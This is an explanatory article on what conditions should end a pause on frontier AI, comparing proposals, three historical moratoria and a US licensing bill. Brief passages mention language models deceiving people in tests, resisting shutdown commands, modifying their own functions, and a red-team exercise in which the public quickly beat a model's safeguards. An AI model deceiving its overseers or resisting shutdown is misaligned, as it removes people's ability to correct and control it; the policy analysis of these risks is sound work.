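# What should be in place before a pause on frontier AI is lifted: licensing, outside testing, weight security, logs, incident reporting and liability

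## What a conditional pause is, and how proposals say it should end

A conditional pause on artificial intelligence (AI) halts development of the most capable AI systems until stated conditions are met. The idea reached a wide public in March 2023 through *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. More than 27,000 people had signed it by early May, but AI companies kept training larger models. Campaigners, academics, treaty drafters and a United States senator have since written their own proposals, and in 2026 the heads of several AI companies began asking for limits too. As of December 2026, no general pause is in force.

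Most of the proposals are clear about what should stop. They are much vaguer about what would have to be true before work starts again, and vaguest about who decides whether those conditions have been met. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) expects companies with money at stake to work to satisfy the letter of a condition whatever its purpose, and warns that opponents of the technology might spend just as freely to prolong a pause after safe development had become possible.

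### What would stop

The systems at issue are large general-purpose models, such as those behind the ChatGPT and Claude chatbots. Developers train such a model rather than programming its behaviour line by line. Training is an automated process that adjusts hundreds of billions or even trillions of numbers, called the model weights, until the model's outputs improve. Anyone who copies the weights and has enough chips can run the model without the developer's permission.

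The weights are also nearly unreadable. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues note that researchers can sometimes find features in the weights that go with certain inputs or outputs, but nobody can say with certainty why a model made a particular choice. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task. Researchers can learn so little from inspecting the weights that arguments about ending a pause are largely about testing.

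A frontier model is, roughly, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* (2023) defines a model as frontier if its abilities come close to or exceed the average of the most capable existing models and it differs from other models in scale, design or resulting mix of abilities. A regulator would struggle to enforce this definition because the threshold changes as new models appear. Drafters therefore tend to use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its proposed agreement, developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 operations as of 2025, the first of them OpenAI's GPT-4.

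Compute is easy to count, but a compute limit becomes outdated quickly because better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with fewer operations. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the number of operations required falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 2.7 × 10^25 operations today would take 10^24 in three years. A fixed ceiling on compute therefore slows progress without stopping it, as Finke also observes. Stopping it would require repeatedly lowering the ceiling or also restricting research into algorithms. MIRI proposes restricting the research, though it concedes that this is "controversial and normally a bad idea".

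Development can stop at three points. A halt on training prevents the company from building the new model. A halt on internal use lets the company train the model but not use it, which matters because companies use their models to help build the next ones. A halt on release keeps the model from customers, but the company's own staff can still use it.

Scher and colleagues argue for the earliest point. They say that once a company has trained a system capable of catastrophic harm, governments must control every use of that system as well as the training of its successors, and that controls on use are more invasive than controls on training. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, favors the middle point. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), a summary of reporting by Axios, Amodei wants a pause of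 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to develop the next. The pause would come with mandatory risk assessments, independent audits and embedded evaluators (outsiders with continuing, employee-like access to the company). David Sacks, a White House adviser, called the plan regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the companies they regulate.

Under the halt that Alaga and Schuett describe, a developer whose model fails a safety test would stop training and deploying that model and similar ones, restrict access to similar models already on the market, and hold back publication of related research. They were less sure that the research itself should stop. A developer can't restrict access to a model after publishing its weights, so they would have participating developers keep frontier weights private.

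### Pacing, pauses and bans

Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing. They said that the option to slow down does not yet exist, technically or politically, and that no company or country will slow down alone. They did not ask for a pause. Amodei followed with an essay in September, and other large developers backed it, as White reported in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* (2026). On 30 November OpenAI's leaders proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, describes these limits as evolving, meaning they could loosen as confidence grows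 in safety, security and alignment (the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend). Somebody would have to judge that confidence at every step, so pacing has the same difficulty as a pause, spread over smaller steps.

A ban has no exit condition. The clearest recent example is the bill Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled in September 2026, which would permanently prohibit superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). A pause can also amount to a ban for as long as its condition is unmet, and some conditions may be impossible to meet. The campaign group PauseAI (2024) asks for a pause until people know how to build powerful systems safely, but adds that the problem may have no solution, in which case nobody should ever train them.

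Conditions can also govern how a pause begins. The Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out* (2025) proposes a "Conditional AI Safety Treaty" under which states would halt development when AI safety institutes find the risks unacceptable. Development would continue by default, with the burden of proof on whoever wants to stop it. An exit condition applies once development has halted, so it puts that burden on whoever wants to resume.

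Proposals for a pause use four kinds of exit condition: a date, evidence about a system, consent, and a working institution. Few rely on only one.

### A date

The 2023 letter called for a pause of "at least 6 months" on training any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. If companies did not agree quickly, it said governments should impose a moratorium. Companies and independent experts were to use the pause to write shared safety protocols, strict enough that any system following them would be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". But the letter did not require the protocols to be finished before training resumed.

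Three weeks later, the Future of Life Institute's *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), a longer brief for governments, replaced the end date with a condition. It described the pause as lasting until companies had such protocols in place, and acknowledged that the government measures it recommended "may not be fully achievable within a six month window". The letter said only that "independent outside experts" would judge the protocols, without explaining who would choose them or what would happen if they disagreed.

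A fixed end date has the great advantage that nobody needs to certify it. Finke, comparing several kinds of exit condition, rates a time limit high on verifiability and on precedent in earlier treaties, but low on accuracy, because the passage of time doesn't show whether the risk has fallen. A developer who expects the pause to lapse can also use it to prepare for a burst of training the day after it ends.

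Chips would keep improving during a pause. PauseAI's *Mitigating pause failures* quotes the researcher Nora Belrose on this problem, known as hardware overhang. If the computation that a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years, it grows 16-fold in ten years and 256-fold in twenty, and a pause that ended all at once would release the whole gain. PauseAI thinks there are strong arguments that an overhang is unlikely, but it would extend the pause to hardware research anyway. In Finke's model, states raise the ceiling on compute in steps, taking each step only when its condition holds. This seems the better design when the restriction is on a quantity, such as compute, though it requires more decisions.

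### Evidence about a system

*Coordinated pausing*, a paper by Alaga and Schuett at the Centre for the Governance of AI, ties both the start and end of a pause to test results. Its scheme has five steps. Evaluators first test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding security flaws in software or helping to develop biological weapons. When a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and on similar models. Other developers are then told of the result and pause their own related work. The first developer isolates the model, finds out why it failed, and adds safeguards. Work resumes once the model reaches a safety threshold.

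The authors suggest that this last threshold might be higher than the one that triggered the pause, with a harder and more varied set of tests. They do not say where either threshold should be. They expect that the decision to resume will involve uncertainty and that whoever makes it will need discretion, so the choice of decision-maker is central to the scheme. They offer four versions.

| Version | What holds developers to it | Who decides that work may resume |
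|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure and whistleblowers | Each developer for itself |
| Pausing agreement | A contract between developers, with penalties | The developers together |
| Mutual auditor | Contracts with one outside auditor | The auditor |
| Required pausing | Law | A regulator, on the auditor's advice |

Alaga and Schuett prefer any of the other three versions to the voluntary one, and they found the mutual auditor especially promising as a balance between what is desirable and what companies might accept. They acknowledge that a company bound only by contract can pay the penalty and carry on, and that competitors who decide together when to restart may break antitrust law. They also warn that companies may refuse to give one auditor power over billions of dollars in revenue. If several auditors share the job, a company that has fallen behind might welcome a failed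 test, because the resulting pause would let it catch up with its rivals.

A test result also depends on how hard the testers tried. Finke describes an experiment in which motivated testers spent about 3,000 hours in total trying to make a protected model produce harmful answers. None of them succeeded on all ten test cases. When the challenge was opened to anybody, several people did so within five days. If a pause had depended on the first result, it would have ended even though the public could quickly beat the safeguard. A usable condition based on test results has to specify who the testers are, what access they have and how much time they get, as well as the required score.

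PauseAI's condition also concerns evidence, but more about the state of knowledge than about any one model. The 2024 version of its proposal would allow training above GPT-4's level only if developers can guarantee safety. A guarantee is a far stricter standard than a passed test, and no current method provides one for a large general-purpose model. Training counts as above GPT-4's level if it involves more than 10^12 parameters (a count of the model's weights), more than 10^25 operations, or abilities that people expect to exceed GPT-4's. The opening line of PauseAI (2025) instead calls for a "temporary pause" on "the most powerful general AI systems", without naming GPT-4. This avoids tying the main demand to an ageing model, but somebody must keep updating which systems it covers.

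### Consent

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute organised a second appeal, this time to prohibit the development of superintelligence. The full text, in the institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* (2025), is a single sentence that sets two conditions for lifting the prohibition. Scientists must reach a broad consensus that developers will build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and the public must strongly support the work. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* (2025) counted more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates.

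The first condition depends on how the profession as a whole judges the evidence. The second requires public consent, which no test can establish. The public might refuse a system that does exactly what its makers intend, for example because of lost jobs or the power it would give its owners. PauseAI's demand for "democratic control" has a similar basis.

The sentence is short, which presumably helped it gather so many names, but it leaves its conditions almost entirely undefined. It does not specify which scientists count or how large a majority makes a consensus. Public buy-in could mean an opinion poll, a referendum or a vote in parliament, and the public could be one country's or the world's.

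Finke considers how to make the scientific half usable. States could appoint a council of experts to estimate the chance of catastrophe with and without the agreement. But governments may weigh the risks differently from their experts, and would then see the council's verdict as a loss of sovereignty. States could instead give the council a list of defined technical problems, like the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics, and resume development once researchers had solved them. This narrower task is easier to judge, but it depends on someone writing the right list in advance, and Finke expects that a survey of AI experts in the United States and China would at present produce many contradictory answers.

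Under MIRI's draft treaty, governments' consent is what counts. It would prohibit training above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for training between 10^22 and 10^24. Scher and colleagues suggest what might justify lifting the limits: an alignment field with a years-long record of solved problems, an established consensus that its methods work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a single AI project under global monitoring. They expect this could take decades.

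None of those conditions appears in the articles on revision and duration. In the full 2025 draft of the *International Agreement*, Article XV gives the treaty unlimited duration, and Article XIV lets an Executive Council amend it by consensus. The council's first members are the United States and China. Its technical staff may adjust the compute thresholds, but the council can veto their changes. In effect, the halt ends only when both countries agree to end it, for whatever reason. A state may withdraw with twelve months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. It would first have to give up or disable its large clusters of AI chips, and the other parties could still act against it, with military force as a last resort.

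The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would require a legislature's consent to lift the pause. Sanders introduced the bill on 25 March 2026, and the Senate referred it to its Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. It would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centres, the buildings full of chips where companies train and run models. Companies could still train models in their existing centres, so the bill would pause growth in computing capacity more than AI development itself.

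The halt would last until Congress had passed one or more laws that met certain conditions. These laws would have to ensure that the federal government reviews and approves AI products before release, that workers share in the economic gains, and that new data centres neither raise household electricity bills nor harm the environment. Affected communities could reject a data centre. One of the laws must also contain a provision that "expressly terminates the moratorium".

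That last clause is the plainest statement in these proposals of who certifies that the conditions are met. Congress would have to vote, and no agency, court or company could declare them satisfied. But the list of aims would not bind a later Congress, which could repeal the moratorium without achieving any of them. The bill would secure a public decision by named legislators, and a stalemate in Congress would prolong the halt, however good the evidence of safety had become.

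### A working institution

The remaining kind of condition is that some body exists and does its job. The federal review in Sanders's bill is one example. PauseAI wants an international agency, modelled on the one that inspects nuclear sites, to approve large training runs and, after outside testing, deployments. Finke recommends creating a new organisation at the start of a five-year halt, which would have those five years to propose the conditions for relaxing the limits. If the states then failed to agree on its proposals, they could extend the halt by two years or end it. Older treaties offer little to copy. Finke reviewed agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer, and found none that names the criteria under which the whole treaty lapses. They mostly set out how a single state may leave.

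An institution is easier to observe than a scientific consensus. Anyone can check whether a licensing office has opened, has staff, and has ever refused an application. The office can also keep judging new models after the pause ends, unlike a date or a single test result. But an office can open without being competent, so a condition that only requires a regulator to exist is easy to meet and proves little. If the condition requires a competent regulator, someone must assess its competence, which moves the problem of certification from the models to the regulator. MIRI's researchers also doubt that a regulator could certify what no scientist yet knows how to achieve.

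The 2023 letter and brief are an early source for much of the current list of institutions. Future of Life Institute staff recommended mandatory third-party audits and certification, access to large amounts of compute only after a risk assessment, national AI agencies, records of safety incidents, and strict liability, under which a developer pays for harm even if nobody proves carelessness. After somebody leaked the weights of Meta's LLaMA model in March 2023, they also wanted developers to put hidden marks in their models, which can help trace a stolen model but do not prevent theft. The pause was meant to hold "the moving target still" while governments put these measures in place. The Future of Life Institute later judged that regulation had made progress but that the technology had advanced faster.

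Six institutions recur in the proposals and laws of 2026, each meant to address a particular way a restart could go wrong. Licensing requires a developer to get government permission to train, use or release a covered model, so that a public authority has the power to stop a dangerous one. In external red-teaming, outsiders try to draw out dangerous abilities or defeat a model's safeguards, in case the developer misses problems in its own tests or plays them down. Weights need security because a thief could run a restricted model where none of the other rules can be enforced. Audit logs are protected records of what systems and people did, kept so that others can reconstruct what went wrong without relying only on the party at fault. Incident reporting makes one company's failure known so that another company doesn't repeat it. Liability is meant for cases where a developer profits from moving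 fast and other people suffer the harm.

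## Three moratoria that were lifted on conditions: recombinant DNA, virus research and Gulf drilling

Scientists and governments have halted dangerous work before and restarted it on stated terms, though nobody has yet had to lift a pause on frontier AI. In three well-documented American cases, the halt was supposed to last until safeguards were in place: containment methods for genetic engineering, a review policy for virus research, and new safety rules for offshore drilling.

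| Work halted | Halt began | Planned end | Formal end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some recombinant DNA experiments | July 1974 | When hazards were better understood or containable | February 1975, for most experiments |
| Federal funding to strengthen certain viruses | 17 October 2014 | Adoption of a new policy, within a year | 19 December 2017 |
| Deepwater drilling in the Gulf of Mexico | 28 May 2010 | After six months | 12 October 2010 |

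### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another. They usually copied the result, called recombinant DNA, inside *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (July 1974) asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The eleven signatories admitted they were worried about "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

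Their letter had no legal force and many scientists protested, but everyone complied, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. It probably helped that the signatories included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had developed much of the technique and were giving up experiments of their own.

Berg and colleagues wanted the halt to last until scientists had either evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to stop the new molecules from spreading. Their letter also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, to set up a committee that would test the hazards, develop containment procedures and write guidelines. It called for an international meeting as well.

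That meeting was held in February 1975 at Asilomar, California, with 150 scientists by the library's count and 134 according to TIME's *Doomsday*. The participants agreed that most experiments could go ahead with precautions matched to the risk, while the most dangerous should wait. They had very few new measurements of the hazards but did have a plan for containment, so they relied on the second condition and left the first for later.

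NIH turned the plan into binding guidelines for its grantees in June 1976, combining physical and biological containment. Physical containment ran from P1, an ordinary laboratory, to P4, a sealed facility like those used for the deadliest germs. Biological containment depended on the strain of bacteria. EK1 was the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*. EK2 strains were so weakened that no more than one cell in 100 million could maintain the foreign DNA outside the laboratory, and an EK3 strain also had to pass tests in animals and people. Stronger containment of one kind could make up for weaker containment of the other. Most work with primate DNA, for example, needed either P3 with EK3 or P4 with EK2. The guidelines banned some experiments outright, including any deliberate release into the environment, and required each institution to have its own committee to review hazards.

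The new system had gaps from the start. It bound only institutions that took NIH money, and companies could choose whether to follow it. It also had little public backing at first. In July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT, and let them resume only in February 1977, after a panel of residents had studied the matter. That winter a team at the University of California, San Francisco, trying to clone the gene for insulin, used carrier DNA that NIH had not yet certified. The researchers destroyed the clones when they realised this, but the public learned of it only months later, from a report in *Science*.

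Meanwhile scientists were doing the evaluation that the 1974 letter had asked for. At NIH, for example, Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin put DNA from a mouse cancer virus into *E. coli* and found that the bacteria were far less able to infect mice than the virus itself. As evidence came in, NIH loosened its technical rules. Revised guidelines that took effect in January 1979 lowered the containment levels and exempted whole classes of experiment, and later revisions exempted most of the rest. The 1979 version also required local committees to include members from outside the institution.

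The guidelines are still in force. They require institutions to report significant accidents within 30 days and some immediately, including any possible exposure in the two highest-containment types of laboratory (NIH 2026). In August 2026 NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed a replacement that would cover all biohazards and loosen the requirements for low-risk work. The replacement was still a draft in late November, according to *Immediate*, Harvard Medical School's list of regulatory changes.

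The recombinant DNA moratorium is the most encouraging of the three cases. The halt was the easy part, because it lasted about seven months, covered a narrow set of experiments, and depended on a small group of people who mostly knew one another.

### Virus research

Gain-of-function research changes an organism to give it new or stronger abilities. To learn which natural mutations to watch for, researchers may make a virus spread more easily or cause worse disease. After safety lapses at federal laboratories in 2014, the US government stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more transmissible among them through the air.

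Under the U.S. Government (2014) announcement, the pause would last until a "robust and broad deliberative process" had led to a new policy on such research. The government expected an expert advisory board and a scientific conference to take six months and writing the policy to take another three, but the process took three years and two months. The condition for lifting the pause did not require anyone to find that the experiments had become safer, and the government that wrote the policy also decided when it was finished.

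The pause was narrower than its name suggests. NIH first identified 18 projects that might be affected. Its staff stopped contract work, but researchers who already held grants were only asked to pause voluntarily, according to the U.S. Government (2014) answers to common questions published that November. Computer modelling was not covered. The head of a funding agency could make a written exception for research "urgently necessary" to public health or national security. The pause eventually covered 21 projects, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*. Donald McNeil reported in the *New York Times* in December 2017 that NIH had made exceptions for ten of them, or nearly half, with five on influenza and five on MERS.

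On 19 December 2017 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a framework for reviewing research on "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens", and NIH ended its funding pause the same day with its *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017). Experts who had taken part in the discussions welcomed the framework, but some told CIDRAP that it left important questions open, such as how to publish risky results responsibly (*Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*).

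The framework required funding agencies to send an HHS review group any proposal that was "reasonably anticipated" to create or use such a pathogen. The group weighed each proposal's risks and benefits. It reviewed four projects, according to *Research Reviews*, published by ASPR, the HHS office for emergency preparedness. The 2014 pause had applied to two of them. The group accepted both with changes in 2018, and NIH released the money in 2019, more than a year after the pause had formally ended. The group rejected the risky parts of the other two, which were referred in 2019 and 2024.

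The reviewers refused half of the cases they saw, but they saw only four in about seven years. That could mean that very little research of this kind was going on, that scientists avoided designing experiments that would need review, or that funding agencies weren't sending cases on. Nobody outside could tell which. In January 2023 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit office of Congress, published a review of the framework. It found that the words "reasonably anticipated" were open to "subjective and potentially inconsistent interpretations" (quoted in Becker's Hospital Review, *HHS' oversight of pathogen research is lacking, report finds*), and that HHS could not be sure it was seeing every proposal it should. In 2026 GAO found that HHS still did not always share key information about its risk reviews with the public.

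The weakness was that the agencies wanting to fund the research decided which proposals reached the review body. The body had competent members and sometimes rejected proposals, so it would satisfy many of the AI exit conditions that require a working institution. An AI regulator that reviewed only the models developers chose to submit would have the same weakness.

In 2024 the government wrote a broader policy, due to take effect on 6 May 2025. Universities had already prepared for it, but on 5 May the White House ordered officials to revise or replace it within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The order also suspended federal funding for research that might count as "dangerous gain-of-function", a second moratorium that was stricter than the first. In June NIH (2025) announced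 that it would accept no requests for exceptions and gave institutions 12 days to search their projects for such research.

The category in the 2025 order turned out to be wide because it described a type of danger, whereas the 2014 pause had named three viruses. Officials found that danger in a good deal of ordinary tuberculosis research. NIH suspended more than 40 awards, at least 22 of them for work on tuberculosis, according to the Treatment Action Group, an advocacy organisation. An NIH official had flagged another 172 for possible suspension.

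The replacement was more than ten months late. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, bans all federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. A single independent body must first review any project that might fall into that class. The 2017 group could approve a risky experiment if its design improved, whereas the new body must make sure that the research isn't dangerous gain-of-function at all.

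The policy also addresses the problem of referrals by requiring researchers to state in writing, under penalty of law, whether their work could qualify. The review body may audit up to a quarter of the "no" answers each year. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the American Society for Microbiology said the policy's broad categories would weaken the country's response to future outbreaks. The society would rather see money go into safe facilities and training.

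The suspension continues for now, and its exit condition is again institutional. Under NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), it will be lifted once agencies have issued guidance and the review body exists. The policy allowed 90 days, until 18 October, to set up the body and 120 days, until 17 November, to issue guidance to institutions. A week after the November deadline, Harvard Medical School's list showed the flagged research as still paused and no new NIH guidance on it. In early December, ASPR was still describing the body in the future tense, with details to follow. When a pause ends only after a government has built something, the government can prolong it by doing nothing, and researchers have no power to meet the condition themselves.

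### Gulf drilling

On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers, and oil from BP's Macondo well poured into the Gulf of Mexico for 87 days. On 28 May Ken Salazar, the Secretary of the Interior, ordered a six-month halt to new drilling in more than 500 feet of water. The order stopped work on 33 exploratory wells but let wells already producing oil continue.

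Companies that served the rigs sued within weeks, and on 22 June Martin Feldman, a federal judge in New Orleans, blocked the order. In his view, the department had not explained why one accident justified stopping every deepwater rig. Salazar issued a new order on 12 July that gave a longer justification and defined the halted work by the equipment on the rig instead of the depth of the water. The new halt would expire on 30 November, or earlier if Salazar was satisfied that drilling was safer and that companies could contain a blowout and clean up a large spill.

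During the halt, the government began replacing the regulator, the Minerals Management Service. The agency had leased the seabed to oil companies, collected their royalties and policed their safety, so it was earning money for the government from the activity it was meant to restrain. Salazar renamed it in June 2010 and moved royalty collection elsewhere in October. Safety enforcement did not get its own agency until October 2011, months after companies had resumed drilling.

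The department announced the rules more quickly, on 30 September 2010. A professional engineer would have to certify the casing and cement in each well. An independent party would have to confirm that the blowout preventer, the stack of valves meant to seal a well in an emergency, could cut through the drill pipe. A companion rule required every operator to run a safety management programme.

Salazar lifted the moratorium on 12 October, seven weeks early. But a company still needed a permit for each well, and had to show that it could reach and deploy equipment to stop a blowout on the seabed. A notice of 8 November explained what the department would look for. No such equipment had been ready in April, so BP spent almost three months improvising. Four big oil companies set up a joint venture, the Marine Well Containment Company, to build a system. Helix, a contractor that had worked on the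 spill, assembled another from vessels it had used there. Both systems were available by early 2011. On 28 February the department gave Noble Energy, which had signed up for Helix's equipment, the first permit for a deepwater well of the kind that the moratorium had stopped. That was 139 days after Salazar lifted the moratorium, slightly longer than the moratorium had lasted.

Critics in the industry called this interval a second, undeclared moratorium, and they had a point. The renamed agency was short of staff and had good reason to be cautious, so missing equipment can't explain the whole delay. In February 2011 Feldman ordered the department to decide several overdue applications within 30 days. Still, officials could publish a rule in a few months and companies could promise to obey it the next day, but a capping stack, the heavy assembly of valves that closes off a runaway well, had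 to be built.

Even Noble's permit depended on contracts and engineering calculations, because nobody had yet tried the new systems at full scale. The first full-scale test came in July 2012, 17 months after the department began issuing permits. Regulators had the Marine Well Containment Company lower a capping stack to the seabed in nearly 7,000 feet of water and test it under pressure.

The new agency's later record is mixed. It tightened the rules on blowout preventers in 2016 and relaxed some of them in 2019. Congressional auditors found in February 2016 that the reorganisation had not fixed long-standing weaknesses, and that the agency was still running investigations under policies from before the spill. The Gulf had no blowout of comparable size in the ten years after Macondo, but such accidents are so rare that this is little evidence that drilling became safer.

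### Where frontier AI differs

In each of these cases, a federal agency already had leverage over the people who had to stop. NIH funded the research, and the Interior Department controlled the drilling permits. Even the voluntary halt of 1974 led to rules that NIH could enforce by withdrawing funding. Frontier AI developers raise their own capital and need no federal permit to train a model, so a government would first have to create that leverage. Even for virus research, the U.S. Government concedes in a footnote to the July 2026 policy that stopping all dangerous gain-of-function work, including privately funded work, would take a new statute.

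Another difference is that AI changes faster. The virus funding pause overran its schedule by more than two years, and the science at issue was much the same at the end. If the computation needed for a given AI ability fell threefold a year, as MIRI's researchers assume, it would drop about 32-fold in the 38 months that the pause lasted. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) calls for developers to publish how long it takes to build a system alongside how long it takes to check it. No one needed such a comparison for oil wells, because drilling one did not make the next one faster to drill.

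Outsiders could also see most of what the earlier moratoria stopped. Biologists published their methods, NIH could send 18 letters because it had the grant applications on file, and drilling rigs are hard to hide. AI companies train their models in private, and a data centre looks the same from outside whether it is training a new model or running an existing one for customers. A scientist who broke the 1974 halt would have found it hard to publish the result, but an AI company can profit from a model without publishing anything about it.

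The earlier halts carried little risk of one country falling behind another. No rival state gained a decisive advantage while American virologists waited three years, and idle rigs mainly cost their owners and the Gulf coast money. With AI, Rosenbacke and colleagues point out, a company or country that stops alone may fall behind without making anybody safer. They also report that Anthropic alone signed computing agreements worth, by one estimate, up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Rig companies with far less at stake took Salazar to court within weeks. But rivals can still agree to inspections. Rosenbacke and colleagues recall that in 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites.

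Finally, the other authorities could reverse their decisions. NIH could raise a containment level, and the Interior Department could suspend a permit and order a well plugged. No regulator can withdraw model weights that somebody has already copied. Virus research comes closest to AI, because nobody can recall a virus that has started to spread, but a virus in a freezer stays there until someone makes a mistake. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that for decisions that cannot be undone, control exists only if someone can intervene beforehand. They add that a power to stop which nobody has ever used or tested is "a claim, not a fact". The Interior Department could issue permits for 17 months before it tested a capping stack on the seabed, because a failure would have fouled one stretch of ocean and engineers could have kept working on the well. They would have no similar way to contain a model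 whose weights had already escaped.

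## Licensing: the proposed US Department of Artificial Intelligence

Licensing would give the US government power over AI developers similar to the power NIH had through its grants and the Interior Department had through drilling permits. A company that needs a licence must wait for an official's approval before it acts, whereas under ordinary regulation it may act until an official objects.

The most ambitious American plan for such a licence is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, unveiled on 23 September 2026. Its other provisions matter more for a conditional pause than the permanent ban that drew most of the attention. The bill would immediately halt work on advanced AI and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Companies could resume only after the department granted them a licence, which the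 bill calls a charter.

### What the bill would do

According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the pause covers "advanced" AI, which the sponsors' section-by-section summary defines as systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. GPT-4 passed that threshold in 2023, so the pause would cover models far behind today's best.

No company could get a licence to build superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary from Sanders and Casar in early September, defined superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. Stan reports a narrower definition in the bill itself, which requires the system to beat people in most domains or tasks. Both definitions also cover any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment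 of humanity. The change in wording matters because the best current models already match experts at many tasks, and a prosecutor could have argued that some of them were illegal under the earlier version.

A company can tell before training whether a model will cross the lower limit by counting the operations, but it has to train and test the model to find out whether it crosses the upper one. A company with a valid charter could therefore spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model that turns out to be illegal to keep, and the department would then supervise the model's destruction.

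The pause would start immediately and end when the department is fully staffed and has set clear rules. The early September summary also required "model review processes", which is a better test because a department can publish rules without being able to examine models. The summary did not name the official who would declare the department ready. If the department decides for itself, a president who wants to end the pause could appoint a small staff, issue a few pages of rules and declare the condition met.

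An unwilling Senate could do the opposite by refusing to confirm a secretary, since a Cabinet department without a confirmed head is arguably not fully staffed. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, and the bureau opened a year later, but the Senate did not confirm its first director until July 2013. Writing rules can also take years. Agencies took about four years on average to finish the 16 federal rules that GAO studied in 2009. A stricter and more useful exit test would require the department to have put at least one existing model through its whole review and published the decision.

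After the pause, any company that builds or sells advanced AI would need a charter. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the company would also have to submit a plan before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it to the public. A board of experts would give the department scientific and technical advice.

The bill lists "superintelligence precursor characteristics", signs that a system may be approaching the kind the bill forbids. They include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, and to modify its own functions. Roll Call reports that the bill would ban systems with these characteristics, while Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign. A ban would be drastic, because language models have already deceived people in tests and developers already use models to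 write the code for later ones. The early September summary describes a less strict approach, in which the department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as resisting shutdown commands. A workable rule would have to specify how much deception or self-modification is too much, and how to measure it.

People who break the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk explains as forced dissolution. The sponsors compare these penalties to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The early summary lists no milder penalties, which may weaken enforcement. Officials need fines or suspensions for violations such as a late report or a sloppy test, because they will hesitate to dissolve a company with thousands of employees.

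Of the six institutions that recur in the 2026 proposals, the bill would fully create only licensing. It would partly provide outside testing, since the department would monitor frontier systems for dangerous capabilities at every stage. In their summary, the sponsors call for "secure" development but don't mention protecting model weights. They also don't mention audit logs, incident reporting or compensation for people harmed by a model. The department could require all of these as terms of a charter, but the reported test for ending the pause would not require it to, so the pause could end with most of the six still missing.

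The sponsors present the bill as a way to make AI companies keep their promises. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders notes in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* that Meta and OpenAI each said in 2025 that they would halt development if they could not make a system safe, and that Anthropic made a similar commitment in 2023. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reports that several employees of leading AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the bill. The Alliance for Secure AI, a group that campaigns on the same risks, praised the sponsors but wanted a "more measured approach".

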